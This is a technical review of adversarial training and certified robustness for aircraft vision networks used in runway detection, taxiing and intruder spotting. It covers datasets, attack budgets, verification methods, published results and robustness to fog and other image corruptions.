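# Adversarial training and certified robustness of aircraft vision networks

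## What aircraft vision networks do and what a robustness claim says

Aircraft vision networks are neural networks that turn images from a camera on an aircraft into information a pilot or flight computer can use, such as the outline of a runway, the type of an object on the tarmac, or the position of another aircraft in the sky. Like other image networks, they can fail when someone changes the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers address this in two main ways. Adversarial training means training the network on images altered, within a set limit, to make it fail. Certifying robustness means proving mathematically that no alteration within a set limit can push the network's output beyond a stated tolerance.

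### Three tasks

The most studied task is finding the runway on approach. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes vision-based landing as a backup for when satellite navigation or the airport's radio landing beams fail. The usual landing chain has three stages, which *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) takes from the company Daedalean. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. A second stage then locates keypoints, typically the four runway corners, in the image cropped to that box. Finally, a geometric calculation called Perspective-n-Point (PnP) uses the corners to compute the aircraft's position and attitude. Some systems merge the first two stages. Theau and Ducoffe, for example, use a single network, YOLOv8-Pose, to find both the box and the corners.

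PnP works because the ground coordinates of the corners are known in advance. For any guess at the aircraft's pose (its position and attitude together), ordinary perspective geometry gives the pixels where the corners ought to appear, and the solver adjusts the guess until those pixels match the detected ones as closely as possible. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write this as

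$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{k} \lVert \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \rVert^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

where $\xi_k$ is the ground position of corner $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ is its detected pixel position, and $\Sigma_k$ is the uncertainty of that detection, so that doubtful corners count for less. Four corners supply eight numbers and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two to spare for a consistency check. If one corner is badly wrong, the four usually stop fitting any single pose. The check has a blind spot, though. Bruvik and colleagues point out that an error which shifts the corners in the same way as a real change of pose leaves no mismatch at all, and the estimate simply moves.

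Even without interference, the position estimates are fairly coarse. On 1,000 images, Theau and Ducoffe found a median position error of about 70 m when they gave a standard solver the true corners, and about 201 m with the network's corners. A working system would not rely on that estimate alone. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes feeding the position into a Kalman filter, which combines it with data from other sensors. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a design in which a monitor also rejects low-confidence detections, implausible corner geometry and sudden jumps in position.

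Recognising objects while taxiing is a simpler problem, since the network gets a picture of one object and returns one label. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studied an Airbus prototype that labels 32 × 32 pixel grey-scale crops as aircraft, vehicle, person, or "negative" for no object. Another taxiing network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller uses those two estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

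Spotting other aircraft ("detect and avoid") is hard mainly because the target looks tiny. In a test flight reported in *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022), the box around an approaching aircraft was less than 15 pixels wide in a 2448 × 2048 image. A tracker follows such detections from frame to frame, estimates where the intruder is, and passes that estimate to a controller that picks an avoidance manoeuvre. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) describes a public test bed for this chain, with 72,000 simulated images and a simulator that counts near mid-air collisions. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports flights of a camera-only system of this kind against real intruders at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h.

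### LARD and the approach cone

Most runway studies use LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) or its successor. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (*LARD*, 2025) created the dataset because they could find no public collection of runway images taken from the front, as on a landing approach. They rendered nearly all of it from satellite imagery in Google Earth Studio and labelled each image with the pixel positions of the four runway corners. LARD 2.0 adds four more image sources and airports with several runways.

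Both datasets start from an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The core of the ODD is the approach cone, a set of allowed ranges for the aircraft's position and tilt.

| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Image sources | Google Earth Studio, plus 103 frames from real landing videos | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane, Flight Simulator |
| Images | about 16,750 | about 110,000 |
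| Resolution | 2448 × 2648 (synthetic images) | 1024 × 1024 |
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (150 m to 5.6 km) from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the runway threshold |
| Sideways angle from centreline | ±4° | ±3° |
| Descent path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30° far out, narrowing to ±10° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24° far out, narrowing to ±18.5° |

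The ODD of both versions assumes good weather, so a result on either dataset doesn't show how a network performs in fog or heavy rain. LARD 2.0 also labels runways as "Extended ODD" when the aircraft views them from somewhat outside the cone.

Performance also depends on the image source. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on X-Plane images, and it did well on X-Plane test images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Results from rendered images may therefore not hold for a real camera.

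Image resolution limits how accurate the later stages can be. LARD 2.0 uses a 60° field of view in its sample scenario. With that field of view, a runway 45 m wide covers only about 7 of the 1,024 pixels across the image at 6 km. If the system judged distance by runway width alone, a one-pixel error in the width would change the estimate by roughly 15%.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and scores

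An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a limit, so that the network fails on it. For example, suppose a camera has four pixels, and a detector computes the first pixel minus the second plus the third minus the fourth, reporting a runway when the total is positive. For pixel values 120, 118, 120 and 119, the total is 3, so it reports a runway. Lowering the first and third pixels by one and raising the second and fourth by one reduces the total to −1, so the detector no longer reports a runway. Nobody would see a change of one grey level, which is 1/255 of an 8-bit pixel's full range, but all four changes lower the total, and their effects add up. A colour image from LARD 2.0 has over three million values that can be changed in this way.

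Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, give the general form for a detector $D$, an image $x$ with true labels $y$, and a change $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(D(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ measures how badly the detector fails, and the attacker can choose it to target missed objects, invented objects or wrong labels. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. In the toy example, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 1 grey level and an ℓ2 size of √4 = 2 grey levels.

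An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker choose between a large change in a few places and a small change in many. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a budget of 1 could change one pixel by 255 grey levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. This makes ℓ2 budgets hard to compare across resolutions. Changing every value by one grey level requires an ℓ2 budget of 0.13 on a 32 × 32 grey-scale image and about 7 on a 1024 × 1024 colour image.

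Some budgets limit semantic perturbations, which are meaningful changes to the image, instead of independent changes to each pixel. Examples are a brightness shift, which adds the same constant to every pixel, a contrast change, and a camera roll measured in degrees.

Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on unaltered images. Any robustness figure should appear alongside it, because a network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. The Airbus taxiing classifier labels 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 85.3%.

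For boxes the basic score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the area they jointly cover. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, work through a case with a predicted box of area 6, a true box of area 9 and an overlap of area 1:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{6 + 9 - 1} = \frac{1}{14} \approx 0.07$$

A perfect match has an IoU of 1. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects, as Ghosh and colleagues warn. Shifting a perfectly matched box 2 pixels sideways lowers the score to 0.96 if the box is 100 pixels wide, but to 0.33 if it is 4 pixels wide.

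Mean average precision at 50 (mAP@50) summarises a detector's performance over a whole test set. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5. Lowering the confidence cut-off step by step gives a curve of precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found). Average precision is the area under that curve, and mAP is its mean over the object classes. On LARD 2.0, a YOLOv8 detector trained and tested on runways inside the ODD reaches an mAP@50 of 0.967. At a required IoU of 0.75, the score drops to 0.812, so a detector can have a high mAP@50 even if some of its boxes fit fairly loosely.

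### The four parts of a robustness claim

Every robustness result here has the same underlying form. For a network $f$, a set of inputs $S$ and a set of acceptable outputs $T$, the claim is

$$f(x') \in T \quad \text{for every } x' \in S$$

together with a fourth part, the strength of the guarantee behind it. The published studies fill in the four parts very differently.

| Study | Network | Input set | Output tolerance | Strength |
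|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues | Taxiing classifier | Noise, brightness or contrast changes to one image | Label stays the same | Proof |
| Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues | Small runway-box network | Noise, brightness or contrast changes to one image | IoU of at least 0.5 | Proof |
| Lébé and colleagues | Object detector | Any change within an ℓ2 budget | None fixed; mAP@50 reported | Attacks only |
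| Theau and Ducoffe | Corner network plus PnP | Camera roll up to 30°, contrast | Position error of at most 1,000 m | Systematic search |
| Durand and colleagues | Runway detector | Distances and glide slopes drawn from the ODD | Runway detected | Sampled estimate |

A robustness proof holds for one exact set of weights, so it no longer applies once the network is retrained. Installation can also change the network, since Durand and colleagues note that converting a model to run on aircraft hardware can slightly modify it, for example by rounding its weights. A claim also depends on which parts of the system count as "the network", because a proof about the runway box does not cover the corners or the position.

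The input set matters just as much. A brightness shift of up to 5 grey levels is a special case of changing every pixel independently by up to 5 grey levels. A proof that covers all the independent changes therefore covers the brightness shift too, but a proof for the brightness shift alone leaves out almost all the independent changes. Most of these sets are built around a single image. Authors usually report the share of test images for which the claim holds, which does not directly show whether it holds for images that fall between them.

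Loosening the tolerance can make almost any system look robust. Theau and Ducoffe's limit of 1,000 m is generous for an aircraft at most 6 km from the runway, and a system that passes could still be useless for landing. A tolerance can also ignore how serious an error is. Requiring only that the label stay the same treats mistaking a vehicle for an aircraft as being as bad as mistaking a person for empty tarmac.

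### Failed attacks, proofs and sampled guarantees

A failed attack shows only that a search found no counterexample, so its value as evidence depends on how good the search was. In the toy example, moving each pixel up or down by one grey level at random gives 16 patterns, and only one of them makes the network miss the runway. Ten random tries would miss that pattern about half the time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. When Theau and Ducoffe attacked the landing chain by varying camera roll, a standard gradient-based method often did worse than picking angles at random. Their preferred search divides up the range of angles systematically and, under certain smoothness conditions, is guaranteed to reach the worst case eventually, but it may miss the worst case if it is stopped after a finite number of steps.

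A robustness certificate is a proof that the input set contains no counterexample. For the toy detector, changing each pixel by less than 0.75 grey levels cannot lower the total by 3 or more, so the detector still reports the runway. For real networks, the proof requires specialised software called a verifier. Elboher and colleagues use theirs to search the allowed set for an input that produces a forbidden output. The verifier returns such an input, shows that there is none, or runs out of time. Exact methods would always settle the question given enough time. Conservative methods are faster but may fail to certify a robust network, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack exists.

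Guarantees based on random sampling come with a stated confidence, which is easy to misread. Some of these guarantees only limit how often failures happen. Enough random trials on the toy detector would show, with high confidence, that fewer than one in ten random patterns removes the runway, but the adversarial example would still exist. Randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, gives a stronger guarantee. It covers every change within an ℓ2 radius, including the worst one, and the confidence accounts only for the chance that the random copies were unrepresentative.

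### Robustness certificates and airworthiness

In aviation, "certified" can also refer to airworthiness certification, an authority's approval of an aircraft or system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grants it in Europe, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it in the United States. It covers hardware, software and the process of developing them, and its requirements depend on the consequences of failure. In the illustrative analysis by Durand and colleagues, a wrong pitch angle could be catastrophic and is allowed at most once in a billion approaches. Failing to detect the runway is less severe, partly because other systems check the detector's output, so the limit is one in 10,000 approaches.

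A robustness certificate can be at most one piece of evidence for such an approval. According to Elboher and colleagues, EASA expects formal verification of networks to become an accepted way to show compliance, but considers current methods limited in the network sizes and kinds of property they can handle. A certificate also covers only inputs close to one image, so it doesn't give the failure rate over the whole ODD that an approval needs.

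Sampling addresses the failure rate directly, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Durand and colleagues used a method that chooses test points more efficiently, and stopped it early, after 33 iterations, to show what happens when a detector misses its target. The estimated failure rate was 58 times the limit. One remedy they suggest is to shrink the ODD and switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

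## Attack tests on adversarially trained runway and aircraft detectors

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its loss, a number measuring how wrong the output is, small on average over the training images. Adversarial training instead makes the loss small on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows. With $\theta$ for the weights, the objective is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

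$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner part is an attack on the current network. Nobody can find the worst-case attack exactly for a network of useful size, so engineers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats. If the attack used in training misses the worst case, the network may not learn to resist it.

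### One training step for a detector

A detector has two losses, one for the object's class and one for the position of its box. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, made an early attempt to extend adversarial training from classifiers to detectors. Their algorithm handles each batch of images as follows, with a budget of 8 grey levels:

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the budget.
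2. Move every pixel 8 grey levels in the direction that raises the classification loss, then clip it to the budget. A pixel with true value 100 that started at 103 would go to 111 and come back to 108.
3. Return to the shifted image from step 1 and do the same with the box loss, which gives a second altered image.
4. Compute the total loss on both altered images and keep the one with the higher value.
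5. Update the weights to reduce the total loss on the images kept.

The algorithm attacks the two losses separately because a change to the image that raises one can lower the other. Suppose that brightening one pixel by a grey level raises the classification loss by 3 units and lowers the box loss by 5. An attack on the sum would darken that pixel, which would lower the classification loss. Zhang and Wang compared the two gradients pixel by pixel and found that they often disagreed in direction and also differed in size, so one loss could outweigh the other. An attack on either loss still damaged the other task, since both tasks rely on the same early layers.

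On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, the standard detector had an mAP@50 of 0.721 on clean images and 0.015 under an attack on the classification loss. Adversarial training on the plain sum of the losses gave 0.387 clean and 0.183 attacked. Training on the worse of two separate attacks gave 0.480 and 0.291, so even the better method lowered the clean score by a third.

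Other papers handle the conflict differently. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) balances the attack across object classes as well as tasks. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) keeps only one of the two attacked images. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reports that classification suffers more than box position, and changes the network's architecture to separate clean from attacked images.

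Some of these gains shrank under better attacks. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, noticed that earlier tests had used PGD steps as large as the whole budget. They repeated the tests with 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The 2022 architecture, whose published mAP@50 under attack was 0.415, fell to 0.007, below the 0.013 of an undefended detector. Zhang and Wang's method and the class-aware method kept some robustness, at 0.196 and 0.210, but training on the plain sum of the losses reached 0.207. The losses do conflict, but handling that conflict specially brought no clear benefit in this test.

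### Costs in training and in flight

An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with $k$ attack steps takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, or about 11 times as much for ten steps. Li, Chen and Hu put ten-step training at the equivalent of a "20×" schedule, compared with "2×" for a method that needs less computation. This tenfold difference is consistent with the estimate.

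The method that needs less compute is called "free" adversarial training. It uses a single backward pass to get the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, and updates them together. It shows the network the same batch four times in a row and makes a quarter as many passes through the dataset, which brings the total compute close to that of ordinary training. Li, Chen and Hu found that free training performed almost the same as ten-step training, with an mAP@50 of 0.697 on clean images and 0.322 under attack, compared with 0.689 and 0.324. With two repeats per batch instead of four, the clean score rose to 0.757 and the attacked score fell to 0.257, so changing the number of repeats gives some control over the trade-off.

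None of this affects how long the network takes to run in flight, because the finished network has the same layers and performs the same number of operations as before, with different weights. Li, Chen and Hu also found that designers can shift computation within a detector without slowing it down. Their redesigned version of Faster R-CNN, a common two-stage detector, ran at 25.6 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, compared with 25.4 for the default design. The absolute speeds would differ on aircraft hardware.

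Latency grows when a defence adds components or repeats computation. For instance, *Robust object detection under adversarial patch attacks in vision* adds a patch-detection layer to the YOLOv5x detector. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) reject randomized smoothing for aerial cameras because it takes thousands of network runs per frame. At 25 runs per second, 1,000 runs one after another would take 40 seconds.

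An attacker can also slow a detector down. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes PhantomSponges, an attack that makes the detector report many objects that do not exist. The false detections overload the final step, which removes duplicate boxes. Latency measured on clean images may therefore be lower than latency under attack.

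### Robust backbones reduce the accuracy cost

Most detectors have a backbone, which turns the image into general-purpose features, and a head, which turns those features into boxes and labels. Engineers usually take a backbone already trained to classify a very large image collection, then train the whole detector on a smaller detection dataset. Earlier work on robust detectors used adversarial examples only in the second stage. In a 2025 journal article, Li, Chen and Hu started with a backbone that had been adversarially trained in the first stage. They then trained the whole detector adversarially, changing the backbone's weights at a tenth of the usual rate to preserve what it had learned.

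The table gives their results for Faster R-CNN. COCO is a harder image dataset with 80 classes. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are backbones of similar size, and ConvNeXt-T is the newer of the two.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean mAP@50 | Attacked mAP@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 8 grey levels | Standard | 0.804 | 0.001 |
| | Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.585 | 0.190 |
| | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 0.697 | 0.322 |
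| COCO, 4 grey levels | Standard | 0.622 | 0.001 |
| | Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.412 | 0.186 |
| | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 0.493 | 0.255 |
| | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 0.554 | 0.324 |

On VOC, the robust backbone halved the loss of clean accuracy, from 0.219 to 0.107, and also improved the score under attack. Training for longer with an ordinary backbone did not close the gap. Adversarial pretraining takes three or four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but most users can download a robust backbone instead of training one.

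The choice of head mattered much less. Under attack on COCO, three detectors with very different heads scored between 0.252 and 0.277 with the robust ResNet-50, and between 0.317 and 0.324 with ConvNeXt-T. Li, Chen and Hu suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so suppressing it early is best.

These figures may overstate performance in aviation, where targets are often tiny. On small objects, defined by COCO as covering less than 32 × 32 pixels, the robust ResNet-50 detector's average precision fell from 0.150 to 0.056 under attack. (This score averages over stricter IoU thresholds, so it is always lower than mAP@50.) The most distant runways in LARD 2.0 and the intruder in the AirTrack flight test would count as small. Zhang and Wang also list small objects among their failure cases.

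### A federated runway network

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) is the main adversarial training study on runway images. In federated learning, several clients train on their own images and send only weight updates to a central server, which averages them, so different operators could in principle train a shared network without exchanging images. The study used five clients, each with 2,800 training images from LARD.

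Li, Angelov and colleagues first trained the backbone, a vision transformer called ViT-L/16 with about 307 million weights, to find lane markings in road images, then froze its weights. Each client learns only a scale and a shift for the features at each layer, plus the output layer, about 7.4 million numbers in all. The scales and shifts merge into the frozen weights after training, so they add no computation in flight.

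Clients train on pairs of images, one clean and one attacked. The training loss penalises differences between their features so that the network responds to both in the same way. The network also normalises clean and attacked features separately because their statistics differ. The attacked images come from seven published algorithms, including PGD and the one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Test images | Clean error | Error under attack | Error under attack, no defence |
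|---|---|---|---|
| 2,221 synthetic | 19.5% | 21.4% | 52.5% |
| 103 real | 26.3% | 29.0% | 59.1% |

The attacks work on an undefended network, but the defended network's error rises by only 1.9 and 2.7 percentage points under attack. Some of the protection seems to come from the federated setup rather than the attacked images. The error under attack on synthetic images was 44.2% with federated training alone and 31.6% with the paired images alone. Li, Angelov and colleagues attribute the gain from federated training to more varied training data.

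The network's robustness is hard to judge, mainly because the study does not report a perturbation budget. A rise of 1.9 points would be impressive if the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, but unremarkable if the limit were one. Without a budget, readers also cannot compare the result with those of the detectors above or with a robustness certificate.

The study also used the same attack algorithms for training and testing, so the results do not show how the network would handle an unfamiliar attack. Lébé and colleagues note that adversarial training of detectors usually depends on a particular attack, budget and loss, and may not carry over to others. Training on several attacks is sensible, because Winter and colleagues found that a mix of strong attacks with different aims protected detectors better than any single one. But a convincing test would hold some attacks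 out of training, as Zhang and Wang did with two published attacks. It would also generate new attacks against the finished network. Li, Angelov and colleagues do not state whether their test attacks used the defended network's own gradients.

The error measure can also hide large errors because it averages six quantities: distance along the approach, two path angles, yaw, pitch and roll. An average of 19.5% could mean 10% on five of them and 67% on distance. The error reported under attack also averages over the seven algorithms. If six of them had no effect on synthetic images, an average of 21.4% would mean the seventh raised the error to nearly 33%, and an attacker would choose that one. It is unclear what the percentages are relative to, particularly for angles that can be close to zero.

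Li, Angelov and colleagues give no clean score for the same network without adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the training reduces clean accuracy. They also do not explain which of the two normalisations the finished network should apply to a camera image when nothing indicates whether the image has been altered.

### Patch attacks with little training data

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places in the scene. It can change the pixels in a small area by any amount but leaves the others unchanged. In August 2026, Wang, Lau and colleagues published ARMOR, a method that protects aerial detectors against such patches when only a few hundred labelled images are available. Its targets are cars seen from above with patches on their roofs, so it is relevant to runway or intruder detection only by analogy.

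Wang and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning was highly unstable with so little data, though they give no figures. ARMOR does not search for worst-case changes. Its first phase is normal fine-tuning. The second blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts patches of random pixels on the cars, so that the network learns to rely on the car itself. After this phase alone, the network falsely detects cars in the background of normal images, so a third phase mixes the original images back in.

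The main tests used the YOLOv3 detector on images from a fixed camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. A second dataset has 541 drone images of a car park. The scores below are the detector's average confidence that a car is present, and the usual cut-off is 0.50. A transfer patch targets the original undefended network, and a defence-aware patch targets the defended one.

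| Test | Normal fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transfer patch | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, defence-aware patch | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed transfer patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone, defence-aware patch | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Moving toy cars with motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars with motion blur, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

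Wang and colleagues then tried five variations of the defence-aware attack on the street images. The strongest started from a random pattern instead of the transfer patch and reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just below the cut-off. Defences need to be tested against such adaptive attacks because *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which compares 11 defences, found that these attacks could substantially bypass existing ones.

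Average confidence probably exaggerates ARMOR's advantage. By average precision, which does not depend on one fixed confidence cut-off, normal fine-tuning scored 0.95 against the original defence-aware patch on the street images, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR. The patch made the detector less confident about cars, but it usually remained more confident about them than about false detections. Lowering the cut-off would therefore have recovered most of the cars on this street, but in a more varied scene it could let in many false detections.

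Training on optimised patches is practical when there is plenty of data. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Faster R-CNN on 118,287 COCO images. They started from a robust backbone and used free adversarial training to keep the computation close to that of normal training. They combined strong local patches with faint noise of up to 4 grey levels over the whole image. On photographs of people, the detector's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.954 without an attack and 0.776 under a patch attack, compared with 0.962 and 0.373 for a standard detector.

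The faint noise was essential, because training on square patches alone gave only 0.354 under the patch attack, no better than the standard detector. Training on pixel noise alone, with Li, Chen and Hu's recipe, gave 0.561, so robustness to small pixel changes partly carries over to patches.

### Intruder and drone detectors

No published study appears to have adversarially trained a camera-based detector of airborne intruders and then attacked it. Smyers and colleagues built AVOIDDS, the public test bed for this task, to compare a detector's performance across natural changes in weather, lighting, location and the position of the other aircraft, not to test it against attacks. Research on drone detection does little to fill this gap. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), for example, studies attacks on detectors that look for drones in images of radio signals,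 and it does not cover adversarial training.

For runways, the federated study is the only one found that focuses on adversarial training, although Lébé and colleagues include it in their experiments on detectors with a limited sensitivity to their input. Part of the reason is that robust object detection is a small field. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) compared *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* with ten earlier surveys of adversarial defences, only one of which covered object detection. Robust backbones and mixed attacks, the techniques that have worked best on everyday photographs, still need testing on approach images, with a stated attack budget and attacks that the network did not see in training.

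## Tests in bad weather, poor light and with degraded sensors

Fog, rain, low sun, blur, compression and sensor noise often change an image far more than any attack budget allows, although, unlike attacks, they are not chosen to do the most harm. On general images, adversarial training with a very small budget helps with noise and blur but makes networks worse in fog and at low contrast. The available weather tests on aircraft images all used ordinarily trained networks, so the effect of adversarial training on those images in bad weather has to be inferred.

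### Corruption benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It contains photographs from the ImageNet classification dataset, degraded by 15 simulated corruptions at five severities each. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as lower contrast and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. Neither dataset includes rain or glare from a low sun.

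*AegisBench* (2026), an audit of person detectors for aerial search-and-rescue images, traces how later benchmarks extended the idea to driving scenes, overhead images and drone video. One of them, 3D Common Corruptions, accounts for scene geometry and exposed failures that 2D image filters missed. Geometry also matters on approach, because fog hides the far end of a runway more than the near end.

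### Results for classifiers, 2019 to 2021

The main measurements of how well robustness from adversarial training transfers to image corruptions are several years old, and their results conflict. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested published adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C. Accuracy was 29.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one, and 35.0% compared with 45.0% for the larger ResNet-152. The losses were largest on the fog and contrast corruptions. Much of the loss was already present on clean images, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.5%, against 75.2% for the ordinary one.

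Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argued that adversarial training had done poorly on corrupted images because earlier studies used existing networks without adjusting the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of about 74.6%. Adversarial training gave 73.8% with a budget of 8 grey levels but 82.7% with a budget of 1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 gave 83.4% and lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.6%. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that budget is less than half a grey level per colour value. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also found that smaller training budgets gave better results on corrupted images.

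The gain nearly vanished on larger images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C with 224 × 224 images, the best budget raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Choosing the budget carefully seems to remove most of the harm, but the large CIFAR-10 gain probably would not carry over to a 1024 × 1024 approach image.

The average also hides opposite effects. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Kireev and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10-C for ordinary training and for adversarial training with three ℓ2 budgets.

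| Corruption | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

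Even a budget of 0.01 lowered accuracy in fog, to 86.7%.

Adversarial training can improve or worsen a network's overall score depending on how the average is taken. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), it raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%. But it worsened the "mean corruption error", which divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and then averages the results, from 100 to 108. This measure gives more weight to the rise in fog error, from 10% to 27%, than to the fall in glass blur error, from 43% to 20%. An aircraft is much more likely to meet fog than frosted glass, so the scores for individual corruptions are more useful here than either average.

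### Fine detail and whole-image changes

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves. High-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and carry edges and texture, while low-frequency waves vary slowly and carry broad areas of light and dark. Random noise has much more high-frequency content than natural images, and blur removes high-frequency content. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies.

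Researchers compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same ℓ2 size. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest. With random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training seems to make a network rely less on fine detail, which an attacker can change easily, and more on the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

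The usual model of fog suggests a more specific reason for the loss:

$$x' = t\,x + (1 - t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Fog changes a pixel's value from $x$ to $tx + (1 - t)A$, where $t = e^{-\beta d}$, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $\beta$ is its density and $d$ is the distance to the object. Suppose a runway is 60 grey levels brighter than the grass beside it. At $t = 0.2$, the difference shrinks to 12. An attacker with a budget of 8 grey levels can erase any difference of up to 16 by darkening the runway by 8 and brightening the grass by 8. Training against that attacker may teach a network to ignore an edge of 12 grey levels, which is the only edge left in fog. This is a conjecture, but it fits the steady fall in fog accuracy as the budget grows.

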